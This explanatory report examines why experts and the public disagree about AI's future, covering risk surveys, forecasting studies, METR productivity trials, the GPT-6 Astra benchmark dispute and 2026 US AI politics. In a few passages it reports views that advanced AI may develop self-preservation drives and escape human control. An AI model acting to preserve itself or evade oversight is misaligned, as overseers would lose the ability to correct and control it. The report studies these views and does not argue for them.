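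The results vary with the topic, which is some reason to trust the method. On jobs, 47.8% of root disagreements were about forecasts, because guests differed over whether new work would replace the old as it has in the past. On friendships and romances with AI, values and definitions seemed to matter more than expected, though with only 65 conclusions on the two sides, the difference could be chance. The developer of a companion chatbot said it made people less lonely. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute this, but he preferred human company and doubted that AI was an adequate substitute.

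### Does knowing the arguments make people worry?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, most of them academics. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe was overstated. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

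Many respondents fit neither cluster neatly. In the whole sample, 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% agreed that such risks were overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

Only 21% of respondents knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, although it names a central premise of the case for a slowdown. Another 63% had at most heard of it. Those who knew the term better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, and Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

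The correlation of −0.23 cannot establish this. Familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in answers, and the cause could also run the other way, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Recruitment may have added to the pattern. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship program that funded the survey, and they were likely both to know the vocabulary and to be worried. Every average Field reports for this group is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only about seven of them answered those questions. Only about 10% of the people he emailed responded.

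Field's own experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned respondents to read one of four short texts, three warnings about technology and one ordinary news article about AI. Opinions moved slightly toward concern, but he could not show that the warnings had any effect. A few minutes of reading is a weak test, but the skeptics in the 2023 collaboration had 80 hours and still ended up at 0.12%. Some experts may well dismiss arguments they have never read, but others remain unconvinced after reading them.

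### Asking researchers for a number

The best-known expert estimate of AI risk comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave much higher numbers. Two similar questions, which added a time limit or other conditions, had medians of 5% or 10%.

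Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the questions and the sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part because he thought many of the questions were written from the doomer's perspective. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would eventually outperform people at every task. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because respondents were asked about extinction without being told how it would happen. Margaret Mitchell, the former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, pointed out that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Others noted that groups tied to effective altruism had helped fund it.

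AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to the criticism that worried people were more likely to take part. The invitation did not mention risk, 15% of those invited took part, and 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, AI Impacts found that the median was also 5%.

That result is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if people who have barely considered the question give the same number as everyone else, 5% may be little more than what a researcher writes down for "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Dietterich doubted that most respondents were performing a careful risk analysis. AI Impacts agrees that there is little reason to think the forecasts highly reliable, but argues that they are worth collecting because policymakers have to act on guesses about the future anyway. It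 adds, correctly, that the answers refute the claim that nobody who works on AI is worried.

Part of the spread between published figures comes from who answered and what they had to imagine.

| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
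| Audience at Harvard, 2026, before a talk | The same, if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded | between 40% and 60% |
| The same audience after the talk | The same | between 60% and 80% |

### An evening at Harvard

The last two rows come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026). In March 2026, Nate Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after the event.

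The median makes the change look bigger than it was. Audience members chose from seven ranges, and the median moved up by one range, but the average estimate rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%. About 61% of the audience did not change their answer.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
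| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers changed their estimates most, as one would expect if the arguments were new to them. The fall among experts amounts to two people. Before the talk, people who knew the subject well gave estimates no higher than those of people who did not, which is evidence against a simple link between knowledge and worry.

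Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who choose to attend such a talk are unusual and may feel pressure to agree with the speaker, who was one of the two researchers. The study had no comparison group and did not survey the audience again a month later. An equally good hour-long talk by a skeptic might have moved newcomers just as far in the other direction.

### Is the dispute philosophical?

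Fisher and Severini argue that people who disagree about the future of AI differ mostly in their philosophies of history and technology. They ask whether AI will transform society and set aside whether the result would be good or bad. "Transformationalists" think AGI is coming and will change everything. Strong transformationalists consider this inevitable, and weak ones consider it probable. Weak "skeptics" also make long-range predictions but expect slower growth, while strong skeptics doubt that anyone can usefully make such predictions.

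Everyone in the debate has to take a position, openly or not, on whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict, and whether technology as a whole grows exponentially, steadily or toward a plateau. Fisher and Severini hold that science cannot prove any of the answers.

Their best illustration is a long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis. Kurzweil, a futurist, accepts that each technology eventually levels off, but says that new ones keep taking over, so progress as a whole is exponential. Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks progress as a whole will level off too. As with METR's trend, past growth alone cannot show who is right. But Modis predicted in 2005 that internet use would settle at about 72% of people, and in the United States it has since passed 90%. People can therefore test a philosophy of technological change by its forecasts,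 even if no single failed forecast refutes it.

The adversarial collaboration limits how far this account can explain fears of catastrophe. Nearly everyone in it expected very powerful AI by 2100, so the skeptics there would count as transformationalists, and the question of whether intelligence needs biology can hardly have divided the group. The two sides differed by 405 years on when AI will take charge, which fits Fisher and Severini's account much better.

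### Where the methods agree

Fisher and Severini read the dispute as philosophical, while Koçak and colleagues, using machine coding, trace it to disagreements about forecasts and causes, which evidence can in principle settle. The adversarial collaboration suggests that both are partly right. Its participants disagreed about causes, such as whether AI would develop dangerous goals and whether society would respond in time. But the evidence they could expect by 2030 would settle little, and until more arrives, people have to rely on general beliefs about how the world works.

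Results from the different methods are more consistent in showing that the present state of AI is not the main point of dispute. Podcast guests seldom contradicted each other about current facts, and forecasters with opposite fears often expected similar things in the next few years. Field's clusters also resemble Koçak and colleagues' groupings of the podcast arguments. In the podcasts, pessimists mostly described systems that escape control, while some optimists said a designed machine would lack the drives to do harm.

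These findings agree, but they are not fully independent, because most of the researchers approached the subject through existential risk and recruited people who were willing to discuss it. None of them compared slowdown advocates with AI ethicists, who often disagree about which harms deserve attention first. That is partly a question of values, so values may matter more in the wider debate than they did among forecasters and podcast guests.

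## Why people read the same evidence differently

Podcast guests on opposite sides of the AI debate rarely contradicted each other about present facts, but drew opposite conclusions from them. One reason is that people have seen different AI systems at work. They also start from different beliefs, disagree about who has to prove what, use the same words in different senses, and stand to gain from different answers.

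### Different experience of AI

In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI at Tesla, wrote on X that a gap was growing in how people understood what AI can do. Many had tried the free version of ChatGPT the year before, laughed at its mistakes and kept that impression. Even people who paid $200 a month could miss the largest improvements if they used AI for search, writing or advice. Programmers and researchers with paid coding agents were watching the agents do work that would normally take days or weeks. Karpathy thought the two groups were talking past each other.

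He gave two causes for the uneven progress. Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. A program can test whether code runs correctly, but it can't easily check whether a letter of condolence is tactful. AI companies also earn more from business uses such as coding, so they assign more staff to those uses.

Both groups can therefore be accurate about what they saw. Karpathy's example was OpenAI's voice mode, which answered simple questions badly while the company's best coding agent spent an hour reorganizing an entire program. Willison (2026) pointed out that voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, though people naturally assume the AI they can talk to is the smartest.

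Some data fit Karpathy's argument. Axios' *The three realities of AI* cites an Anthropic report from March, which found that experienced users attempt harder tasks and succeed more often. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April about how much AI had increased the value of their work. Workers reported larger gains if they used AI more, had used it for longer, or used the coding agents Claude Code or Codex.

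But people who benefit more from AI also have more reason to use it, so the survey can't show that use changed anyone's opinion. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. The survey also covered only technical workers, and its results concern their work, not their views on AGI or extinction. A better test would give a paid coding agent to a random half of a group of casual users for a month, then compare the two halves' forecasts.

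Exposure to AI cannot explain why people who know the same tools disagree. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Axios describes "resisters" who understand AI and want no part of it. Sarma and colleagues found that even coworkers with similar training disagreed widely about when AGI will arrive.

### Different starting beliefs

People who agree about what a piece of evidence means can still end up far apart, because they add it to different beliefs. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change:

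odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. Suppose the ratio is 4. Someone who gave a 50% chance that AGI is near had odds of 1 to 1, which become 4 to 1, or 80%. Someone who started at 1% had odds of 1 to 99, which become 4 to 99, or about 4%.

| Starting belief | After one such result | After two | After four |
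|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 31% | 64% | 97% |
| 1% | 4% | 14% | 72% |

After one result, the gap between the first person and the last grows from 49 percentage points to 76. The first may think the last is ignoring the evidence, although both multiplied their odds by four. More results would eventually bring their estimates together, but only if the results were independent. Four records set by the same model on similar tests should change the odds much less than the last column shows.

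People also disagree about the ratio itself, which is how much likelier the evidence is if AGI is near than if it isn't. According to Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project called METR's time-horizon measure the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. Witkin thinks it is almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers, because the tasks are unrealistic and METR timed a small, biased sample of people. If two people start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AGI is near, a new record on METR's graph can affect them differently. One who thinks the record is four times likelier if AGI is near moves to 80%, while one who thinks it is equally likely either way stays at 50%.

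The same evidence can even move two people in opposite directions. For example, a company might announce a nearly perfect score on a set of puzzles but publish nothing about ordinary jobs. One person thinks this announcement has a 60% chance if AGI is near and a 20% chance otherwise. Because it is three times as likely if AGI is near, their belief that AGI is near rises from 50% to 75%. Another person reasons that a company close to AGI would show off its results on real work, so they put the chances at 30% if AGI is near and 60% if it isn't. For them the announcement is half as likely if AGI is near, and their belief falls from 50% to 33%. Distrust of the company would not be enough to cause this fall, because someone who thinks the announcement is equally likely either way would stay at 50%.

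It is unclear how often people move further apart after reading the same evidence. In a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two studies, and each side said it had become more convinced of its original view. Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock looked for such a backlash in three larger experiments, published in 2020, and found none. Neither project was about AI.

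Reactions to the METR report that helped change Kokotajlo's mind in November 2026 show how much earlier expectations affect the way people read evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated a twofold speed-up in AI progress, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Thezvi changed his own views only slightly because he had expected something similar. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

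It is too harsh to say, as thezvi does, that anyone who changed their mind a lot had made a mistake beforehand. Someone who gave the result a 20% chance should react strongly when it happens, but 20% may have been a sensible estimate from public information. Readers also had to take much of the report on trust because of Anthropic's redactions, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

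Anyone who refuses to change their mind can also use a low starting belief as an excuse. We can distinguish them from people who really started out doubtful only if people write down beforehand what they expect and how much each possible result would change their minds.

### Who has to prove what

In 2001 Yudkowsky used a toll bridge to show that "conservative" can mean opposite things. A conservative revenue estimate is based on half as many drivers as expected, while a conservative bridge design allows for ten times as many, most of them in heavy trucks. People who assume that AI will change little are conservative in the first sense, and people who plan for a superintelligence are conservative in the second.

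Suppose two officials agree that a new model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. One restricts a model only if she is 95% sure it is dangerous, so she lets the company release this one. The other allows a model only if he is 95% sure it is safe, so he forbids the release.

In November 2025, the METR researcher Hjalmar Wijk responded to Anthropic's report that its heaviest users of Claude felt about twice as productive. In comments reposted by the LessWrong user wunan, he suspected that the figure was inflated, but he also complained that Anthropic had given "very little evidence ruling out" a dramatic acceleration of AI research. A weak survey can't establish whether such an acceleration is happening. Someone who wants proof of danger will therefore see no reason to stop, while someone who wants proof of safety will object to continuing.

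People with similar beliefs can want different policies because they apply different burdens of proof. This difference explains much less of the gap between the 0.12% and 20% forecasts in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, because the organizers asked for probabilities, not decisions.

### Different meanings

In METR's survey, the median worker said AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. When METR asked how much AI increased the value of their work, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. A researcher might use AI to build an interactive display of their data in an hour instead of a day, but the display may not matter much to the project. A newspaper could report either figure as AI's effect on productivity.

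When people disagree because they measured different things, they can clarify the dispute, and sometimes end it, by saying what they measured. Disputes about "AGI" are harder to settle because people define the term differently, and test results can't determine which definition to adopt. OpenAI defines it by economically valuable work, while the ARC Prize Foundation defines it as the ability to learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently.

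### Interest and loyalty

Motivated reasoning means holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard than welcome evidence. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested it by giving Americans a table of invented results. They told some people that the numbers came from a skin cream trial, and others that they came from cities with and without a ban on carrying concealed handguns. When the table was about guns, people interpreted it correctly more often if the right answer suited their politics.

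No comparable experiment on AI seems to exist, so the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Researchers could run one cheaply by presenting the same figures as results from a test of either an AI system or a fertilizer, and checking whether AI company employees and AI critics make different mistakes.

One example comes from the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports Fortune's finding that OpenAI changed five figures in its announcement after publishing it. OpenAI changed Astra's reported rate of invented answers from 4.2% to 2%, and later back to 4.2%. Most of the changes favored Astra, as one would expect if OpenAI's staff looked harder for errors that hurt their own model. But two of Anthropic's scores went up, and an executive at another AI company told Fortune that figures often change in the last hours before a launch.

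Critics can also see what they hoped to see. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called it "*extraordinarily* vindicating" that Astra built symbolic models of the puzzles it solved, because he had argued for such models for nearly a decade. The ARC Prize Foundation's detailed description of the symbolic notes is good evidence for part of this, and his conclusion may be correct even though it suits him.

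Loyalty to a group's earlier work can affect how people read evidence, just as money can. METR thinks its staff probably reported small gains from AI because they knew from its 2025 trial how easily people overestimate AI's help. It also says they may give their own organization's findings too much weight.

### Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of simple video games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that people had solved all 135 games when the test came out in March 2026, while the best AI model scored 0.37%.

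On September 3 the ARC Prize Foundation published results for Astra under two set-ups, which differed in the software around the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls them Standard and Provider Adapter. The Standard set-up is the same for every company's models and carries forward only the notes a model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves Astra's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories, using features that OpenAI built.

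| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

OpenAI had already offered an explanation for such gaps in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). It says that the official set-up discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again every turn. The set-up also dropped the oldest moves once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. On this view, 62.7% is the score of a model with a poor memory, and customers who use OpenAI's products get a version that remembers more.

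ARC Prize thinks the two set-ups measure different things. The Standard one supplies everything a player needs to solve the games, and the foundation believes a future AGI should be able to solve them with it. It also allows fair comparisons between companies. Many reports, including one by TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% on the other set-up with Sol's 7.8% on the Standard one. Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard set-up, still a large improvement in two months.

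People have good reason to distrust special set-ups. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with software tailored to that game, and 0% on an unfamiliar one. But OpenAI's features are general, any developer can use them, and they contain no strategy for these games, so the 99.9% is more impressive than a score that engineers achieved by building in the solution.

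The human side of the comparison is also slippery. A score on ARC-AGI-3 depends on how few moves a player needs. According to The Decoder, the yardstick for each game is the second-best of ten first-time players, and the score for a level is

(yardstick player's moves / player's moves)², up to a maximum of 1

If the reference player needs 28 moves, someone who finishes in 40 scores only 49%. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, called Sol's 7.8% both "scandalously bad and scandalously good". He was comparing it with people, who he said reliably score over 90%, and with GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43%. But OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. If that estimate is right, Astra may have beaten the average tester even in the Standard set-up, although it played a different and probably harder set of games.

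None of this settles whether Astra is AGI. In its launch post, OpenAI said Astra had reached the top of the test. ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games, unlike the real world, have fixed rules and goals. Marcus thinks the key question is how robust Astra's models of unfamiliar situations are. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no score for Astra on GDPval, the company's test of professional tasks, even though OpenAI defines AGI by economic work. TNW reported that Astra did no better at launch than its predecessor on a broad index from the research firm Artificial Analysis.

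We could test whether memory explains the gap by letting other companies' models keep their reasoning too and running them on the same private games. If they all improved sharply, the Standard scores would understate what current models can do. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2%, cleared every level in a set-up built by Nvidia. That suggests memory or other software was the obstacle, but the evidence would be weaker if Nvidia had fitted its software closely to the games. Success at open-ended work would be better evidence for the larger claim about AGI than any further score on ARC-AGI-3. Marcus suggested the ten tasks in his bet, and in September he knew of no AI that had managed any of them.

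### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports METR's trial with 16 programmers, who worked on 246 real tasks in large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They first listed the tasks and predicted how long each would take. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each one. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

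The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they believed it had cut it by 20%. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted a reduction of nearly 40%.

This counts against the argument from exposure, because the programmers had used the tools themselves and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Nobody knows why. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that Rush told IBM the study does not fully address the question.

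Some readers took the trial as proof that AI coding tools are hype. Becker and colleagues, who ran it, warned that the result did not mean AI was useless elsewhere or that later models would not help in the same setting. The programmers they studied knew their projects extremely well, the projects had very high standards, and fewer than half of the programmers had used Cursor before.

The follow-up trial was even easier to misread. METR began it in August 2025 with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones (METR, 2026). With AI, the original group took 18% less time and the new group took 4% less. But the confidence intervals ran from 38% less to 9% more for the original group and from 15% less to 9% more for the new one, so neither result rules out a slowdown.

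METR also thought the trial had probably missed much of AI's benefit. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. Suppose AI halves the time for 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the rest. The true saving is 20%, but if programmers hold back half of those 40 tasks, the trial will measure only 12.5%. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off more people.

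| Reader | Interpretation of the follow-up |
|---|---|
| METR | AI probably speeds programmers up more than in early 2025, but the data are only very weak evidence of how much |
| Bowley | Anyone who reports an 18% boost is wrong, because the trial produced no reliable result |
| Birchtree | Newer tools have probably changed the picture since the famous slowdown |
| *Vibe Coding* | The estimate for the original programmers is essentially unchanged |

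The first three readings differ mainly in emphasis. Bowley (2026), in *METR’s developer productivity research*, was correcting people who quoted the 18% without METR's warning about the data. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes both that warning and METR's belief in a larger speed-up. The claim in *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, is hard to reconcile with METR's figures, which went from 19% more time to 18% less. METR described the new result as "a speedup of -18%", and a reader could easily take the minus sign to mean a slowdown.

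Later analysis has not settled the size of the effect. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speed-up overall and 12% on tasks where programmers had expected AI to help a lot. That suggests their expectations were partly right, but they overestimated how much AI would help. In METR's survey, technical workers looking back to March 2025 thought AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable. The programmers whom AI slowed down were using AI tools at about that time, so the survey answers may be too high as well.

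METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which people could not choose their own tasks. Everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster, using one of two Claude models that METR assigned at random. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. This is good evidence that Fable 5 is more useful than Opus 4.6 for this task, but it doesn't show how either compares with working without AI, because everyone used AI.

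We still lack a trial like this one with a third group that has no AI, in which people also estimate how much time they saved. If current tools made them faster and their estimates came close to the measured savings, the 2025 misjudgment would look like a product of early tools and an unusual setting. If they still overestimated the benefit, we would have to give less weight to the staff surveys that AI companies cite. METR has suggested another test. The median worker in its survey said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month, and METR would like to ask again with a real chance that workers will lose the tools.

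## Alliances between camps and people who changed sides

People who disagree about what AI will do can still want the same law. A senator who expects superintelligence, a parent who blames a chatbot for a child's death and a town resident worried about electricity bills may all want to restrain the same companies. Such alliances grew quickly in the United States in 2026, while two rival networks of donors spent about $117 million on the midterm elections.

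### Sanders and Bannon on one stage

On September 15, 2026, the socialist senator Bernie Sanders and the nationalist Steve Bannon, who once advised Trump in the White House, spoke one after the other at the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. The Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, organized the event. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), the assembly also drew religious leaders, actors and parents of children who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

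Sanders warned that AI could escape human control. He announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and hoped that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced AI. Business Standard reports that he has also proposed a moratorium on new data centers and a one-time 50% tax on leading AI companies. Bannon wanted to stop China from getting American chips and technology and remove Chinese nationals from AI labs.

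Sanders and Bannon both said that technology executives had too much power, but Curi (2026) notes in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* that their policies toward China differed sharply. A treaty needs Beijing's cooperation, and Bannon's embargo would make that harder to get. He could argue, though, that China would have less bargaining power without American chips.

An alliance like this holds together best on measures that each member would want anyway.

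| Measure | Reasons supporters have | Where they part |
|---|---|---|
| Letting states regulate AI | Protecting children and consumers; Congress has not acted | How far a federal law should override state laws |
| Outside audits | Finding bias; finding signs that a model is escaping control | What auditors should test first |
| Limits on data centers | Electricity bills; slowing AI | Some neighbors would be content to see the center built elsewhere |
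| Tighter chip controls | Beating China; limiting who can build dangerous AI | Whether to negotiate with Beijing |

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). It was the most lopsided vote so far, and senators could support it without agreeing on what those state laws should contain.

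### The split on the American right

Accelerationists such as Sacks want light federal rules in place of state laws. Populists such as Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley distrust the AI companies. Hawley and the Democrat Dick Durbin have sponsored a bill that would treat AI systems as products, so that people could sue over harm the systems cause. The Republican leaders in Congress are closer to Trump but differ in emphasis. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies should police safety themselves and that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States. John Thune, who leads the Senate Republicans, favors a "light touch" but was helping to write a bipartisan bill on the riskiest models.

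Some Republicans in the states want to keep their own powers over AI. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, would leave catastrophic risks to the federal government but keep state authority over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety. He objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

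Not every conservative who fears AI wants to regulate it. In *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a columnist for The Blaze shares Sanders's worries about jobs, privacy and the power of technology companies. But he believes in limited government, so he is reluctant to call for new regulations and expects to disagree with Sanders about the remedy.

### Campaign money

Leading the Future, a group of political committees, wants light federal regulation, while Public First wants stricter oversight. Most of the figures below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

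| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent backers | Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman | Anthropic, Amodei |
| Midterm spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates who won seats in Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

The win rates are weak evidence of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, reports a similar pattern for the cryptocurrency industry's main committee, which won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favorite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White also finds that most of the money the two industries spent on competitive races went to losing candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*,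 reports that most of the Republicans whom AI committees backed also lost. The largest general election sum was the $4.8 million that two committees spent backing Senator Darline Graham, who lost, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Leading the Future won its best-known victory in June, when Bores, who wrote New York's AI law, lost his congressional primary. But the race made OpenAI employees so angry that Brockman, who had already given $25 million, withdrew a planned donation of the same amount to the group. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that by late October the industry's committees were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

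Campaign spending did not always follow the camps' positions on AI regulation. In North Carolina, Public First, whose donors want regulation, helped Representative Valerie Foushee defeat a populist challenger from the left who also wanted it. In Florida, Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on Byron Donalds, who then backed state AI rules that its donors oppose.

Democrats campaigned against large technology companies and won both houses of Congress. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) treats the result as a repudiation of Silicon Valley's donors, but also describes national conditions that strongly disfavored Republicans. So nobody can tell from the results alone how many people changed their votes because of AI.

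### The White House accord

Trump wrote on September 14 that AI "destroying Humanity" was a "HOAX". Fifteen days later he and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company signed an accord on the safety of "super intelligence". Anthropic's Amodei and Nvidia's Huang could both sign it because it did not require them to agree about how dangerous AI is.

The companies accepted four layers of oversight, including internal controls, outside audits and scrutiny by their boards, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord is voluntary, though the White House was considering making it binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry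 accord* that an executive order came out the same day and that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies rather than regulating them.

The administration's position had already shifted somewhat. In December 2025 Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. In June 2026 he issued an order on frontier models that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all praised, according to Fortune (2026). In October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

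CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that each company agreed with officials on December 3 to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. Each also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be harder to check whether the auditor sees enough or what happens to a company that ignores the findings.

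### What the new Congress can pass

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even united Democrats would need four Republicans to pass one. Overriding a veto by Trump takes two thirds of each house, or 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives if everyone votes.

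Some bills have support from both parties. On November 9 the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect electricity customers from the costs of data centers, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July, covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. As introduced, it would have stopped states from adding their own rules on audits and incident reports. On November 19 its Democratic sponsor released a revised outline that would keep stronger state laws in place. That should please the states, but it removes much of what the industry wanted from a federal law.

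AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) expects Democrats to struggle, partly because Congress moves more slowly than AI. Democrats also disagree about procedure. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

### People who changed their minds

Hinton changed his mind about the facts. Until early 2023 he thought machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away. That May he announced he had left Google so that he could speak freely, and told The New York Times that he no longer believed this. He changed his mind partly because language models had begun to do things he had not expected, such as explaining why a joke was funny. He was also persuaded by the argument that copies of a digital model can share what each has learned, which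 brains cannot do. He had no obvious financial interest in warning people about his life's work, though at 75 he was giving up less by leaving than a younger researcher would have.

Altman's changes of position follow his company's situation more closely. In 2023 he asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models, but in May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". Although models were more capable by then, a new administration that disliked regulation had taken office. He could argue that two more years of releases had gone better than he had feared. In September 2026 he called for a slower pace, after the Hugging Face attack but also after Hawley had opened an inquiry into it.

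Musk's actions seem to have changed more than his beliefs. He signed the pause letter in the month he incorporated xAI, and later said he would pause advanced AI if he could but thought a pause was unrealistic. In 2026 he spent more than $445 million on the midterms, including about $224 million for Republicans in Texas, although the party's leaders reject the slowdown he endorsed that September. Either AI risk was not his main reason for giving, or he thought he could do more about it as an ally of the party in power.

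The political scientist Francis Fukuyama wrote in Persuasion that, as he learned more about AI's possible future, he had "come to better appreciate the real dangers". He does not run an AI company and was not defending his own forecast, so self-interest is less likely to explain his concern than an AI executive's.

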